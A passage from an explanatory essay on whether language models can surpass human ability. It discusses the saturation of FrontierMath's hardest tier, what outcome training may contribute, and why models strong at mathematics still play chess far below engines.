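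Recent results in mathematics rule out the simplest version of the human limit, because they show that a system that began by predicting human text can end up far above the average person. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult, original math problems whose answers a program can check. Most people couldn't solve any of the problems in Tier 4, its hardest level. In September 2026, Epoch AI judged that tier saturated, meaning that the best models solve so many of its problems that it no longer distinguishes between them.

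The result doesn't show that predicting text was enough. Current leading models have had outcome training, usually write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and may use tools. Companies don't publish how much each of these contributes. Silver and Sutton could fairly point out that rewards for correct answers are close to what they recommend. The result also doesn't settle whether the training added abilities. To find out, researchers would have to let the base models try the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, but companies seldom release the base models behind their best products.

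The same caution applies to the higher chess ratings of models that reason before they move, and to the fact that newer models now answer correctly the trick questions that earlier models got wrong.

It is harder to explain why models that do well in mathematics still play chess far below the level of engines. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the models' original training text contained plenty of mathematics and very little chess. Dionisopoulos and colleagues add that chess records are plentiful but developers rarely give them much weight, whereas mathematics and programming have benefited from years of work on good training data. Developers also have stronger commercial reasons to improve a model's code than its chess.

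Mathematics and chess also differ as tasks. A model solving a mathematics problem can abandon a bad approach and start again before it submits its one answer. In chess it has to commit to a move every turn, and a single bad move may lose the game. It also has to keep track of the pieces as they move in every line of its written analysis, and models often misread even the current position.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could include much more chess in a large model's original training and then train it on the outcomes of whole games. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest evidence comes from the 7-billion-parameter model of Dionisopoulos and colleagues, which improved a good deal once it had learned from engine moves.
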